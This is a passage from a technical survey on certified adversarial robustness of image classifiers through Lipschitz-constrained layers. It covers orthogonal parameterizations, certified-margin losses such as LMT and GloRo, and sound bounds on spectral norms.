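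The strict version of this approach rules out several standard components. Li and colleagues drop batch normalization because it rescales its input. They replace pooling and strided convolutions with a rearrangement that moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels, and let convolutions wrap around the image edges instead of padding with zeros. They also leave out residual connections, arguing that a residual block which preserves gradient norms can only be the identity plus a constant. This is true of a block that averages its input with a 1-Lipschitz transformation of it, because the average of two vectors of equal length is shorter than either unless they are the same, but the argument does not cover other kinds of residual block.

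### Turning a free matrix into an orthogonal one

Most orthogonal layers use a parameterization. The optimizer adjusts an unconstrained matrix $\theta$, and the layer computes its weights from $\theta$ with a function whose output is always orthogonal. Ordinary optimizers work unchanged, and after training one can compute the weights once and store them.

The Björck–Bowie iteration, which is the Parseval update with its coefficient raised to ½, turns $\theta$ into an orthogonal matrix over several rounds. Implementations first scale the starting matrix so that its norm is at most 1, which guarantees convergence as long as no singular value is 0. According to the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), three rounds are often enough during training, and the final weights get more, such as 15. The extra rounds are needed for small singular values, since three rounds raise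 a value of 0.1 only to 0.33. Stopping early still keeps the norm at most 1, because singular values that start below 1 never rise above it, but the layer shrinks some inputs more than an orthogonal layer would.

The Cayley transform reaches an orthogonal matrix in one step. It starts from $A = \theta-\theta^\top$, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that $A^\top = -A$. The weights are

$$Q = (I-A)(I+A)^{-1} .$$

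The inverse always exists because the eigenvalues of a real skew-symmetric matrix are purely imaginary, so $I+A$ has no eigenvalue of 0. To see that $Q$ is orthogonal, transpose it. Transposing turns $A$ into $-A$, which gives $Q^\top = (I-A)^{-1}(I+A)$, and therefore

$$Q^\top Q = (I-A)^{-1}(I+A)(I-A)(I+A)^{-1} .$$

The two middle factors commute, since both are built from $A$ and the identity. Swapping them makes everything cancel and leaves $I$.

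For example, let

$$\theta = \begin{pmatrix}0.3&-0.2\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad A = \begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $Q$ have length 1 and are perpendicular, so $Q$ is orthogonal. Here it is a rotation by about 53 degrees. The diagonal of $\theta$ does not affect $Q$. The transform cannot produce every orthogonal matrix. Its outputs all have determinant 1, which excludes reflections, and it only approaches a half-turn as $\theta$ grows without bound.

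The matrix exponential, $\exp(A) = I+A+A^2/2+A^3/6+\dots$, also turns a skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one. Its transpose is $\exp(-A)$, which is its inverse.

### Orthogonal convolutions

A convolution on a 32-by-32 image with 64 channels corresponds to a matrix with 65,536 rows and columns, far too large to orthogonalize directly. Published methods instead either work on spatial frequencies or build a small kernel that is orthogonal by design.

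If the convolution wraps around the image edges, a Fourier transform splits it into one small complex matrix per frequency. In the example this makes 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64, and the convolution is orthogonal exactly when all of them are unitary, the complex version of orthogonal. The Cayley layer applies the Cayley transform to each one. LOT instead computes $\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1/2}$, the orthogonal matrix nearest to $\theta$ and the limit of the Björck–Bowie iteration, which requires an inverse square root. BRONet, a 2025 network, uses the block reflector

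$$I-2\,\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top ,$$

where $\theta$ has fewer columns than rows. This reverses every direction that the columns of $\theta$ span and leaves perpendicular directions alone, so lengths don't change. In all these layers the resulting kernel is as large as the image. The network therefore does the multiplication on frequencies, with a Fourier transform and its inverse for each layer, even after training.

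Li and colleagues' BCOP (block convolution orthogonal parameterization) keeps the kernel small. Its building block uses a projector $P$, a matrix that keeps the part of a channel vector in some subspace and discards the rest. In one dimension, the output at position $i$ is $Pv_i+(I-P)v_{i-1}$, so one part of each vector stays in place and the rest moves by one pixel. The two parts are perpendicular and both are kept, so the total squared length stays the same. BCOP composes vertical and horizontal versions of these blocks with one orthogonal matrix across channels. A 3-by-3 kernel needs two blocks in each direction.

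The set of orthogonal convolutions consists of disconnected pieces, and gradient descent cannot jump from one to another. Li and colleagues prove that one-dimensional orthogonal convolutions with kernel size $K$ and $n$ channels form $2(K-1)n+2$ pieces, or 258 for a kernel of size 3 and 64 channels. They address this by doubling the number of channels, since a single piece with $2n$ channels can reproduce every BCOP convolution with $n$ channels. This requires four times as many parameters, and BCOP still covers only some of the orthogonal convolutions in two dimensions.

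SOC (skew orthogonal convolutions) applies the exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution. For each input, it approximates the exponential with a fixed number of terms from its power series, which it computes by applying the same small kernel repeatedly. Brau and colleagues note that the layer therefore has no precomputed kernel to store, so classifying an image takes longer when the layer uses more terms.

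Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, give up exact orthogonality. Their layer, AOL, divides column $i$ of $\theta$ by the square root of

$$\sum_j \left|\theta^\top\theta\right|_{ij} ,$$

which guarantees a norm of at most 1 without any iteration or matrix inverse. (*LipNeXt*, discussed below, omits the square root in its summary of AOL, and the guarantee fails without it.) Two columns of length 1 with an inner product of 0.6 have sums of 1.6, and the division changes the singular values from 1.26 and 0.63 to 1 and 0.5. Perpendicular columns of length 1 pass through unchanged. Overlap between columns therefore shrinks the layer, which gives training a reason to remove it, and Prach and Lampert find that the learned weights end up close to orthogonal.

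### Residual layers with norm 1

An ordinary residual block has a constant of up to 1 plus its transformation's constant. The convex potential layer (CPL) keeps the residual form but ties the two halves of the transformation together:

$$f(x) = x-\frac{2}{\|\theta\|_2^2}\,\theta^\top\sigma(\theta x+b) ,$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU. Consider two inputs that differ by $d$. ReLU changes each coordinate of their difference by some factor between 0 and 1, so the outputs differ by

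$$\left(I-\frac{2}{\|\theta\|_2^2}\,\theta^\top D\,\theta\right)d ,$$

with those factors on the diagonal of $D$. The eigenvalues of $\theta^\top D\,\theta$ lie between 0 and $\|\theta\|_2^2$, so those of the whole bracket lie between −1 and 1, and the outputs are no further apart than the inputs were. The subtraction is essential to the proof, because adding the same term would give a constant of up to 3.

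The SLL layer of Araujo and colleagues replaces the single scale $2/\|\theta\|_2^2$ with a separate one for each hidden unit, computed from sums like those in AOL. Juston and colleagues extend the construction to residual blocks with several inner layers and constrain those layers jointly. They report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL on 121 tabular datasets. It is an open question whether the gains carry over to image classifiers.

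### Updating weights on the orthogonal manifold

The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices. With a parameterization, the optimizer updates parameters outside this surface, and every forward pass maps them onto it. The optimizer can instead start from an orthogonal matrix $X$ and move only along the surface.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, train certified networks this way. With $G$ the ordinary gradient, the basic update has two steps:

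1. Compute $S = \tfrac12\left(X^\top G-G^\top X\right)$, the skew-symmetric part of $X^\top G$.
2. Replace $X$ with $X\exp(-\eta S)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices, so $X$ stays orthogonal. Taking only the skew-symmetric part discards the component of the gradient that would stretch $X$. The actual optimizer applies Adam's running averages before the second step.

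Computing an exact matrix exponential at every step would be too slow, but large networks train with small learning rates, around $10^{-3}$, so the matrix in the exponent is also small and a few terms of the series suffice. *LipNeXt* stops after the squared term if the matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of its summed squared entries) is below 0.05, adds one or two more terms for norms up to 1, and computes the exact exponential beyond that. Stopping after the squared term makes the layer's norm slightly too large, by at most about 2 parts in 10 million per step. Rounding in low-precision arithmetic probably causes a larger error.

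These errors accumulate, so once per epoch the optimizer computes a singular value decomposition and resets every singular value to 1. It also periodically moves the weights back to about halfway along their recent path, which stabilizes training. On CIFAR-10, leaving out either step lowered certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by less than one point.

The method has no counterpart for convolutions, since nobody has found an update that acts directly on a kernel and keeps the convolution orthogonal. *LipNeXt* avoids convolutions and mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels by one position. To justify this, Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the edges preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. Each block applies an orthogonal matrix to the channels,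 shifts a quarter of them (a sixteenth in each of four directions), and then applies the inverse matrix. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 85.0% with this design, 62.2% with no shifts, and 79.0% when all channels shifted.

### What the layers cost

In 2019, the norm itself took the most computation. Li and colleagues point out that computing a convolution's exact norm takes longer for larger images, whereas the amount of computation in BCOP depends only on the kernel. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) then compared the memory use, speed and certified accuracy of many of the later layers. Brau and colleagues report in their 2026 tutorial that the residual form of CPL and SLL improved performance in that comparison. They do not rank the layers, because the best choice depends on the available memory and compute, the architecture and the target radius.

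The 2024 comparison predates BRONet and *LipNeXt*. Hu and colleagues have since timed training on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs, on one machine with eight H100 processors. Of the three, only LiResNet penalizes the bound instead of fixing it, and it estimates norms by power iteration.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 |
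| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 |

*LipNeXt* trains about twelve times as many parameters as BRONet in slightly less time. Keeping its weights orthogonal adds at most five matrix multiplications per update and nothing to the forward pass. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which current software handles poorly at low precision, and LiResNet sometimes overflowed in the 16-bit format that *LipNeXt* uses. The timings come from the *LipNeXt* paper itself. They don't isolate the effect of the manifold update, because the three architectures differ in more than their layers.

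The amount of computation a layer needs matters more because the layers certify similar numbers of images when the rest of the training is alike. Hu and colleagues list seven earlier methods trained on CIFAR-10 with extra generated images, and their certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 ranges only from 76.4% to 78.3%.

### ReLU and the absolute value

Even when the weights are orthogonal, the activations between them can shrink the gradient. ReLU passes no gradient through a unit with a negative input, and if every layer is 1-Lipschitz, no other layer can scale the gradient back up.

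The product bound can be larger than a network's Lipschitz constant. For example, the absolute value, $|x|$, has Lipschitz constant 1, because its slope is −1 or 1 everywhere except at 0. A ReLU network can compute it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The first layer sends $x$ to $(x,-x)$, and the last layer adds the two results. Each layer has norm √2, so the product bound is 2.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot compute $|x|$ with a product bound below 2, whatever its weights. The slope of $|x|$ jumps by 2 at zero, and a hidden unit with input weight $a_i$ and output weight $c_i$ contributes a jump of $|a_i|c_i$ at the point where it switches on. These contributions must add up to 2, and their sum is at most $\|a\|_2\|c\|_2$, which is the product bound.

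A loose Lipschitz bound shrinks the certified radius. Suppose a classifier uses the sign of $|x|-1$ to separate points within distance 1 of zero from points further out. At $x = 3$ the score is 2 and the boundary is 2 away, but if $|x|$ is built from ReLUs, the layer-norm product is 2 and the certified radius is only 1. Composing ten such absolute values gives a bound of 1,024 for a function whose Lipschitz constant is still 1.

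Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) raised this kind of objection to layer-norm certificates in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. They agreed that a small Lipschitz constant can make a classifier robust and showed that classifiers with strong guarantees of this type exist. But they argued that the available methods of computing the constant had theoretical as well as practical limits.

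### Sorting instead of cutting off

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) replaces the usual activation with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups of equal size and sorts each group. The version with groups of two, called MinMax or MaxMin, returns the larger and the smaller value of each pair. Sorting only rearranges the values, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix and the gradient keeps its norm as it passes back through the activation.

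A network with MinMax activations can compute the absolute value with a Lipschitz bound of exactly 1. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$ and has norm 1. MinMax then sorts the two values, giving $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$. The last layer, which also has norm 1, subtracts the second value from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$, giving $|x|$.

Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks with limited layer norms can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. This weakens the objection that norm limits rule out useful functions. However, Brau and colleagues caution that the proof works in ℓ∞ distance, so it does not immediately cover networks whose layers all have spectral norm 1, which the ℓ2 certificate requires.

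Li and colleagues measured the practical benefit by estimating the Wasserstein distance between real images and images from a GAN. This distance is the largest difference in average output that any 1-Lipschitz function can achieve between the two sets. A network with a bound of 1 can only underestimate it, so a higher estimate means that the network uses more of its allowed slope. These are the results for a GAN trained on CIFAR-10:

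| Convolution | ReLU | MinMax |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled to norm at most 1 | 3.07 | 3.29 |
| Orthogonalized reshaped kernel | 4.20 | 4.95 |
| BCOP | 4.39 | 5.34 |

MinMax raises the estimate by 22% with orthogonal convolutions, which also preserve the gradient's norm, and by 7% with rescaled ones. Leino and colleagues likewise found that MinMax beats ReLU in GloRo networks, which train with an extra "cannot certify" class.

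Later work suggests that the exact form of the activation matters less. *LipNeXt* takes the absolute value of only a fraction of the channels. Hu and colleagues prove that MinMax is the same operation, with half the channels, between two rotations. Rotating a pair $(x_1,x_2)$ gives $(x_1-x_2,\ x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, and taking the absolute value of the first entry and rotating back gives the maximum and the minimum. Orthogonal weights on either side can absorb the rotations, so the two activations are equally expressive. In tests on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, MinMax and three versions of the new activation had certified accuracies within a point of each other. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) proposes a zigzag function with slopes of 1, −1 and 1 as a more expressive replacement for MinMax, and notes that 1-Lipschitz networks generally struggle more to fit their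 training data than to generalize from it.

The obstacle with the absolute value is specific to plain chains of ReLU layers, and a residual connection of the right form removes it. With a single input, $\theta = 1$ and $b = 0$, the convex potential layer computes $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove that residual ReLU networks built from such layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded, closed region. Their first construction doesn't limit the norm of the initial linear map, so its layer norms alone are not enough to guarantee a bound of 1, but their second, which has fixed width, limits the norm of every layer.

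## Training for the certified margin itself

A network with a product bound of 1 still needs a margin of 0.2 to certify a prediction at 36/255, and limiting the layer norms doesn't create that margin. The margin can be small by ordinary standards. Brau and colleagues plot a 1-Lipschitz network around the same CIFAR-10 image as the ordinary ResNet-56, which had a margin of 10.2 there. The 1-Lipschitz network certifies the image at about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34 under the margin formula.

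Ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the scores, so larger weights can lower it without enlarging the certified radius. Certified training includes both $L$ and the margin in the loss, so larger weights alone don't lower the loss on an image that falls short of the required radius.

### Lipschitz-margin training

LMT, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, has one main setting, a target radius $c$. Each training step goes as follows:

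1. Compute the scores $F(x)$ with an ordinary forward pass.
2. Run one round of power iteration per layer, starting from the vector saved at the previous step, and multiply the estimated norms to get $L$.
3. Add $\sqrt2\,cL$ to the score of every class except the correct one.
4. Apply softmax and cross-entropy to the altered scores.
5. Backpropagate through both the scores and $L$, and update the weights.

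Step 2 computes the norms of the batch-normalized layers from the stored variances, which the network will also use after training, while the forward pass uses the variances of the current batch. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that this mismatch did no harm in practice.

After step 3, the correct class still has the highest score exactly when the margin exceeds $\sqrt2\,cL$, which is the condition for a certified radius above $c$. Training the altered scores for accuracy therefore trains the original network for certified accuracy at radius $c$. After training, the network predicts from its ordinary scores, without the offset.

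Step 5 is where LMT differs from a loss with a fixed margin. If $p$ is the probability that softmax gives the correct class after the offset, the derivative of the loss with respect to $L$ is $\sqrt2\,c\,(1-p)$. By the chain rule, layer $k$, with norm $\sigma_k$ and leading singular vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$, receives the extra gradient

$$\sqrt2\,c\,(1-p)\,\frac{L}{\sigma_k}\,u_k v_k^\top .$$

This has the same direction as the gradient of Yoshida and Miyato's penalty, but it is strongest for images that miss the target and fades as $p$ approaches 1. It also comes from the product of the norms, which the certificate uses, rather than the sum of their squares.

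Tsuzuku and colleagues found that two adjustments stabilize training. The first reduces the offset for images that the network does not yet classify well. The code adds the smaller of $\sqrt2\,cL$ and the current margin to each wrong class's score, or nothing if the prediction is wrong. For example, with a full offset of 0.707 and a margin of 0.4, each wrong class gains 0.4, so the runner-up ties with the correct class. The second adjustment starts with a small $c$ and raises it linearly to its target over the first five epochs.

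### GloRo

Leino and colleagues leave the class scores alone and add an extra class, written ⊥, which stands for "cannot certify". If $j$ is the class with the highest score, the score of ⊥ is

$$F_\perp(x) = \max_{i\ne j} F_i(x) + \sqrt2\,cL .$$

The score of ⊥ is an upper bound on the score a rival could reach, relative to class $j$, after any input change of length $c$. Class $j$ beats ⊥ exactly when its lead over every rival exceeds $\sqrt2\,cL$, which is the condition for certifying the input at radius $c$. No other class can beat ⊥, because ⊥ never scores below the runner-up. If ⊥ wins, the prediction may still be stable.

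Tighter bounds for each pair of classes work here too. If $K_{ij}$ bounds how fast the lead of the predicted class $j$ over a rival $i$ can change, the score of ⊥ is the largest value of $F_i+cK_{ij}$ over all rivals. With $c = 0.25$, a rival with score 2 and constant 2 gives 2.5, while one with score 1.9 and constant 3 gives 2.65, so the lower-scoring rival can determine the score of ⊥.

Training uses standard cross-entropy over all the classes including ⊥, whose entry in the label vector is always zero. An image has a low loss only if the correct class scores higher than ⊥ and every other class.

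A network can also decline to classify an input at deployment by outputting ⊥. Without this option, no classifier that uses more than one label can be stable at every input, since some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a boundary. Leino and colleagues prove that if the network outputs ⊥ wherever it cannot certify its label within radius $c/2$, no two inputs anywhere in the input space that are within distance $c$ of each other receive different ordinary labels. If two such inputs both receive ordinary labels, their midpoint lies within $c/2$ of each, so its highest-scoring label must match both of theirs.

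### The same scores under three losses

Suppose a three-class network gives an image the scores 3, 2 and −1, the first class is correct, $L = 2$ and $c = 0.25$. The offset is $1.414 \times 0.25 \times 2 = 0.707$.

| Loss | Correct class | Second class | Third class | ⊥ | Loss value | Derivative with respect to $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 3 | 2 | −1 | none | 0.33 | 0 |
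| LMT | 3 | 2.707 | −0.293 | none | 0.58 | 0.155 |
| GloRo | 3 | 2 | −1 | 2.707 | 0.76 | 0.124 |

Each loss value is $\log(1+\sum e^{-g})$, where the sum is over the correct class's leads $g$ over the other entries in its row. For LMT, the leads are 0.293 and 3.293, which gives $\log(1+0.746+0.037) = 0.58$. For GloRo, the leads are the ordinary 1 and 4 over the other classes and 0.293 over ⊥, which gives $\log(1+0.368+0.018+0.746) = 0.76$.

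The certified radius is $1/(1.414\times2) = 0.354$, which is above the target, and the correct class still has the highest score in both methods. If the target were 0.4, the offset would be 1.13 and ⊥ would have the highest score, 3.13. Both losses remain well above zero for an image that has already met the target, so training keeps widening its margin and reducing $L$, though less strongly than for an image that misses the target.

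### Weighing accuracy against robustness

Plain GloRo combines two goals, predicting the right class and making the prediction certifiable. Leino and colleagues got higher certified accuracy from a second version that separates these goals, modelled on TRADES, an earlier adversarial training method. Its loss is ordinary cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's outputs with and without ⊥. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.

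The divergence has a simple form. Adding ⊥ scales every ordinary class probability down by the same factor, $1-p_\perp$, where $p_\perp$ is the probability of ⊥. The divergence of the output with ⊥ from the output without it is then $-\log(1-p_\perp)$, and the loss becomes

$$\text{cross-entropy} - \lambda\log(1-p_\perp) .$$

(The printed definition lists the two outputs in the opposite order. Under the usual convention that would make the divergence infinite, because the ordinary output gives ⊥ a probability of 0.)

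With $\lambda = 1$ this equals plain GloRo. In the example, $p_\perp = 0.35$, so the second term is 0.43 and the total is again $0.33 + 0.43 = 0.76$. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on certification through the second term, which does not depend on whether the prediction is correct. Leino and colleagues used $\lambda = 1.2$ throughout training on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, they raised it from 1.2 to 10 over 800 epochs.

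### Classes that pose no threat

LMT adds the same offset to every wrong class, however far behind it is. In the example, the third class trails by 4, so an attacker would need a change of at least 1.41 to bring it level, more than five times the target. Even so, LMT raises the downward push on its score from 0.013 under ordinary cross-entropy to 0.021. GloRo lowers it to 0.009 because ⊥ takes up part of the probability. Leino and colleagues cite this as an advantage of GloRo over LMT.

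The effect grows with the number of classes. Suppose there are 200 classes, with one rival at 2 and the other 198 at −1. Under LMT, those 198 distant classes produce 91% of the pressure to reduce $L$, and the total pressure is almost seven times as large as under GloRo. The network becomes smoother than necessary for the nearest rival, which lowers accuracy.

EMMA, which Hu, Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps LMT's form but varies the offset from image to image. As Brau and colleagues describe it, the offset depends on the runner-up, so the loss encourages a large radius only against the class that is close. Tsuzuku and colleagues had already suggested using a separate $c$ for each pair of classes. Confusing a person with a cat matters more than confusing two breeds of cat, so the first pair could have a larger $c$.

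### Hinge loss and temperature

The most literal way to demand a margin is the hinge loss,

$$\max\left(0,\ \sqrt2\,cL-M\right),$$

which is zero once the certified radius reaches $c$ and grows linearly with the shortfall. In the example it is zero, because 0.707 is less than 1. The hinge suits networks whose layer norms training cannot change. If $L$ is free, shrinking all the scores towards zero shrinks $M$ and $L$ together and sends the loss to zero without certifying anything new.

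Cross-entropy with an offset is a smooth version of the hinge. Prach and Lampert added a temperature $t$ to it, which gives

$$t\,\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{i\ne y} e^{\,(m-F_y(x)+F_i(x))/t}\Bigr),$$

where $m$ is the offset, the lead that the loss demands of the correct class. With $m = \sqrt2\,cL$ and $t = 1$, this is LMT. As $t$ approaches 0, it becomes the hinge loss.

The temperature matters most when every layer has norm 1, because the scores then cannot spread out. In such a network with ten classes and a target of 36/255, the offset is 0.2. An image whose correct class leads all nine others by 0.6 is certified at 108/255. At $t = 1$, the gradient on its correct score is 0.86, close to the 0.92 for an image whose ten scores are all equal. At $t = 0.05$, the two gradients are 0.003 and 0.998, so training concentrates on images that have not reached the target.

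This fits the trade-off that Brau and colleagues report. Higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii, because images that are already safe keep gaining margin, but they also reduce clean accuracy more. By contrast, the loss used for BRONet in 2025 includes a logit-annealing term that weakens the gradient for images whose margin is well above the target, so that the network's limited capacity goes to images with margins closer to it. Logit annealing should therefore help most at the target radius and less at larger ones.

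### Slack and the scale of the scores

When $L$ is free, the network can in effect change its own temperature by scaling its scores. In the worked example, multiplying all the scores by 10 also multiplies $L$ by 10, so the predictions and the radius of 0.354 stay the same, but the LMT loss falls from 0.58 to 0.05. Halving the scores raises the loss to 0.72, again without changing the predictions or certificates.

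The scale therefore affects how strongly the loss penalizes slack, the amount by which a training image falls short of the required margin. At a large scale, LMT is close to a hinge and concentrates on the images that miss the target, while at a small scale nearly every image contributes. If training reduces $L$ and the scores shrink with it, more images contribute to the loss even if the settings stay fixed.

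Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, propose a Calibrated Lipschitz-Margin Loss to control slack. They show that GloRo with a fixed temperature does not control it. This is expected, because the effect of a fixed temperature depends on a scale that changes during training. Dividing the scores by $L$ before applying the temperature removes this dependence.

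### Maximizing the radius directly

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, add the certified radius itself to the loss. For an image of class $y$, the radius is the smallest value of

$$r_i = \frac{F_y(x)-F_i(x)}{L_{yi}}$$

over the other classes, where $L_{yi}$ bounds how fast the difference between the two scores can change. The minimum depends on one rival at a time, so they replace it with a smooth version that involves them all:

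$$R_t = -\frac1t\log\sum_{i\ne y} e^{-t\,r_i} .$$

$R_t$ never exceeds the true minimum and falls below it by at most $\log(K-1)/t$ for $K$ classes. With ten classes and $t = 10$, the shortfall can reach 0.22, which is larger than 36/255. Keeping it below 0.01 requires $t$ to be about 220.

The full loss is cross-entropy plus $\lambda\,g(R_t)$, where $g$ is a decreasing function and the second term applies only to correctly classified images. A strictly convex $g$ would give the most weight to the images closest to a boundary, but Fazlyab and colleagues saw no significant gain from this and used a linear $g$. Unlike LMT's offset, the radius term does not change when the scores are rescaled.

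The separate constants for each pair of classes serve the same purpose as EMMA's changing offsets. Penalizing the whole network's constant also raises a lower bound on the radius, but a cruder one, so Fazlyab and colleagues argue that it acts less directly on the margin. On their CIFAR-10 network, the pairwise constants average 11.3, against 23.4 for $\sqrt2$ times the whole network's constant, so on average the same lead certifies about twice the radius. (Both figures use a tighter bound than the product of layer norms.)

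These constants take more computation as the number of classes grows, since ten classes make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500. The method also has several settings to tune by hand, including $\lambda$, $t$ and $g$, which Fazlyab and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Choosing the target radius

The natural starting point for $c$ is the radius at which the network will be tested. A slightly larger target often works better because margins tend to be smaller on new images than on training images. Leino and colleagues trained their ReLU networks with targets 10% to 50% above the test radius. For their networks with MinMax activations, they used the test radius on three of the four benchmarks and a target 10% larger on the fourth.

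The certified radii after training can be larger or smaller than the target. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained an SVHN network with a target of $c = 0.01$, and its median certified radius was about 0.029, almost three times the target. Raising the target tenfold to $c = 0.1$, with a slightly altered network, less than tripled the median, to a little above 0.08, and clean accuracy fell from 96% to 86%.

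Raising the target gradually helps because early in training almost no image meets it. Leino and colleagues compared a constant target with linear and logarithmic increases, and kept the simplest option when the results were similar. They found that the target often didn't need a schedule if $\lambda$ had one. For the ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, they also trained for 20 epochs on the ordinary loss before adding the robust one.

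If two images of different classes are a distance $d$ apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than $d$, so no network can certify both at more than $d/2$. Leino and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of images in which different classes are more than $2c$ apart, some classifier can certify every image at radius $c$ using a single global Lipschitz constant. For two classes, this classifier scores each input by its distance to the boundary of the nearest-neighbour classifier, with a positive sign on one side and a negative sign on the other. This distance never changes faster than the input moves, so the score has Lipschitz constant 1. The theorem does not show that gradient descent will find such a classifier, or that the product of its layer norms would be close to 1.

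If the target $c$ is too large, training drives the network towards a constant function. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that constant functions become optimal when $c$ is extremely large. With two classes, the average signed radius of the training images gives a threshold. An image's signed radius is $M/(\sqrt2L)$, which is negative if the network misclassifies the image. When the average is below $c$, a network whose scores are all zero has a lower loss under LMT with the full offset than the current network at any positive scale, because the loss is a convex function of the scale and its slope at zero is proportional to $c$ minus the average signed radius. Training can then reduce the loss simply by shrinking the scores.

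This failure is easy to recognize because the product bound and the margins fall together and clean accuracy drops towards chance. With ten balanced classes, the loss settles near $\log 10 = 2.30$ for LMT or $\log 11 = 2.40$ for GloRo, which adds an extra class. A smaller target or a slower increase usually prevents it. A milder form is harder to spot because the network still learns, but clean accuracy keeps falling as $c$ rises and certified accuracy at the test radius stops improving. The best target is then smaller, even if it leaves more training images short of the test radius.

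## Computing the layer norms so that the certificate is sound

LMT and GloRo train with a quick estimate of the product bound that can be slightly too low. This does little harm during training, because the estimate only needs to push the weights in roughly the right direction. But a certificate's proof holds only if $L$ is at least as large as the network's true Lipschitz constant, so anyone certifying predictions should recompute the norms once the weights are final. This computation runs only once, so it can take minutes or even hours.

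### Why power iteration overstates the radius

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. For the matrix diag(2, 1) and starting vector $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the first estimate is 1.58 instead of 2, which overstates the radius by 26%. The next two estimates overstate it by 2.3% and 0.15%. If the estimate for each of 20 layers is 1% too low, every certified radius is 22% too large.

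More rounds reduce the error, but the estimates don't show how much error remains. From the start $(0,1)$, power iteration on the same matrix returns 1 in every round, because the vector has no component in the direction that the matrix stretches most. From a start close to $(0.001, 1)$, the first two estimates are 1.000002 and 1.00002, so a program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.001 would stop there, at about half the true norm.

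A random start makes such extreme cases unlikely, but convergence can still be slow. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, ran power iteration on 100 random matrices of size 2,000 by 1,000. It needed more than 2,000 rounds to converge fully, and up to 5,000 for some matrices. Going from 10 rounds to 100 reduced the error only tenfold, and the estimate was too low at every round. Random matrices are a hard case because their largest singular values lie close together. Nearly orthogonal layers are easier because they stretch every direction by almost the same amount, so even the first estimate is close.

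### An upper bound that holds with high probability

Tsuzuku and colleagues use a 1998 theorem by Friedman to turn the estimate into an upper bound. The starting vector must have independent, normally distributed entries. At round $k$, let $R_k = \|W^\top W u\|_2$, where $u$ is the current vector scaled to length 1. $R_k$ approaches the squared norm from below. If the layer has $d$ inputs and $\Delta_k = d\,(R_k-R_{k-1})$, then

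$$\|W\|_2^2 \le R_k+\tfrac12\left(\Delta_k+\sqrt{\Delta_k(4R_k+\Delta_k)}\right)$$

with probability above $1-\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which is about 20%. A guarantee this weak is useless alone, but the rounds can run on 128 random starts at once, like a batch of images. The largest of the 128 upper bounds then fails with probability below $10^{-12}$. With the starting vector of the diag(2, 1) example, the formula gives 2.24 after three rounds and 2.06 after four.

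The factor $d$ makes this method demanding for convolutions. A layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 image has 65,536 inputs. If its norm is about 1, bounding the squared norm to within 1% requires successive values of $R_k$ to differ by only about $1.5\times10^{-9}$, which probably takes many rounds. The computation also needs double precision, because neighbouring single-precision numbers just above 1 are $1.2\times10^{-7}$ apart.

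### A reshaped kernel has the wrong norm

Convolutions add a separate source of error if the code computes the norm of the reshaped kernel $W'$, as Yoshida and Miyato's penalty does, instead of the layer's own norm. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that

$$\|W'\|_2 \le \|\text{convolution}\|_2 \le \sqrt n\,\|W'\|_2 ,$$

where $n$ is the largest number of kernel positions that can cover the same input pixel. For a square kernel of side $k$ with stride $s$, on an image whose side is $N$ after padding,

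$$n = \left\lceil\frac{\min(k,\ N-k+1)}{s}\right\rceil^2 .$$

On ordinary images, a 3-by-3 kernel with stride 1 has $n = 9$, so the factor is 3. With stride 2, $n = 4$ and the factor is 2. If the kernel is as large as the padded image, $n = 1$ and the two norms are equal.

The upper bound holds because the output at each position is $W'$ times one window of the input, and the squared lengths of all the windows add up to at most $n$ times the squared length of the input. The lower bound holds because an input can be zero outside a single window.

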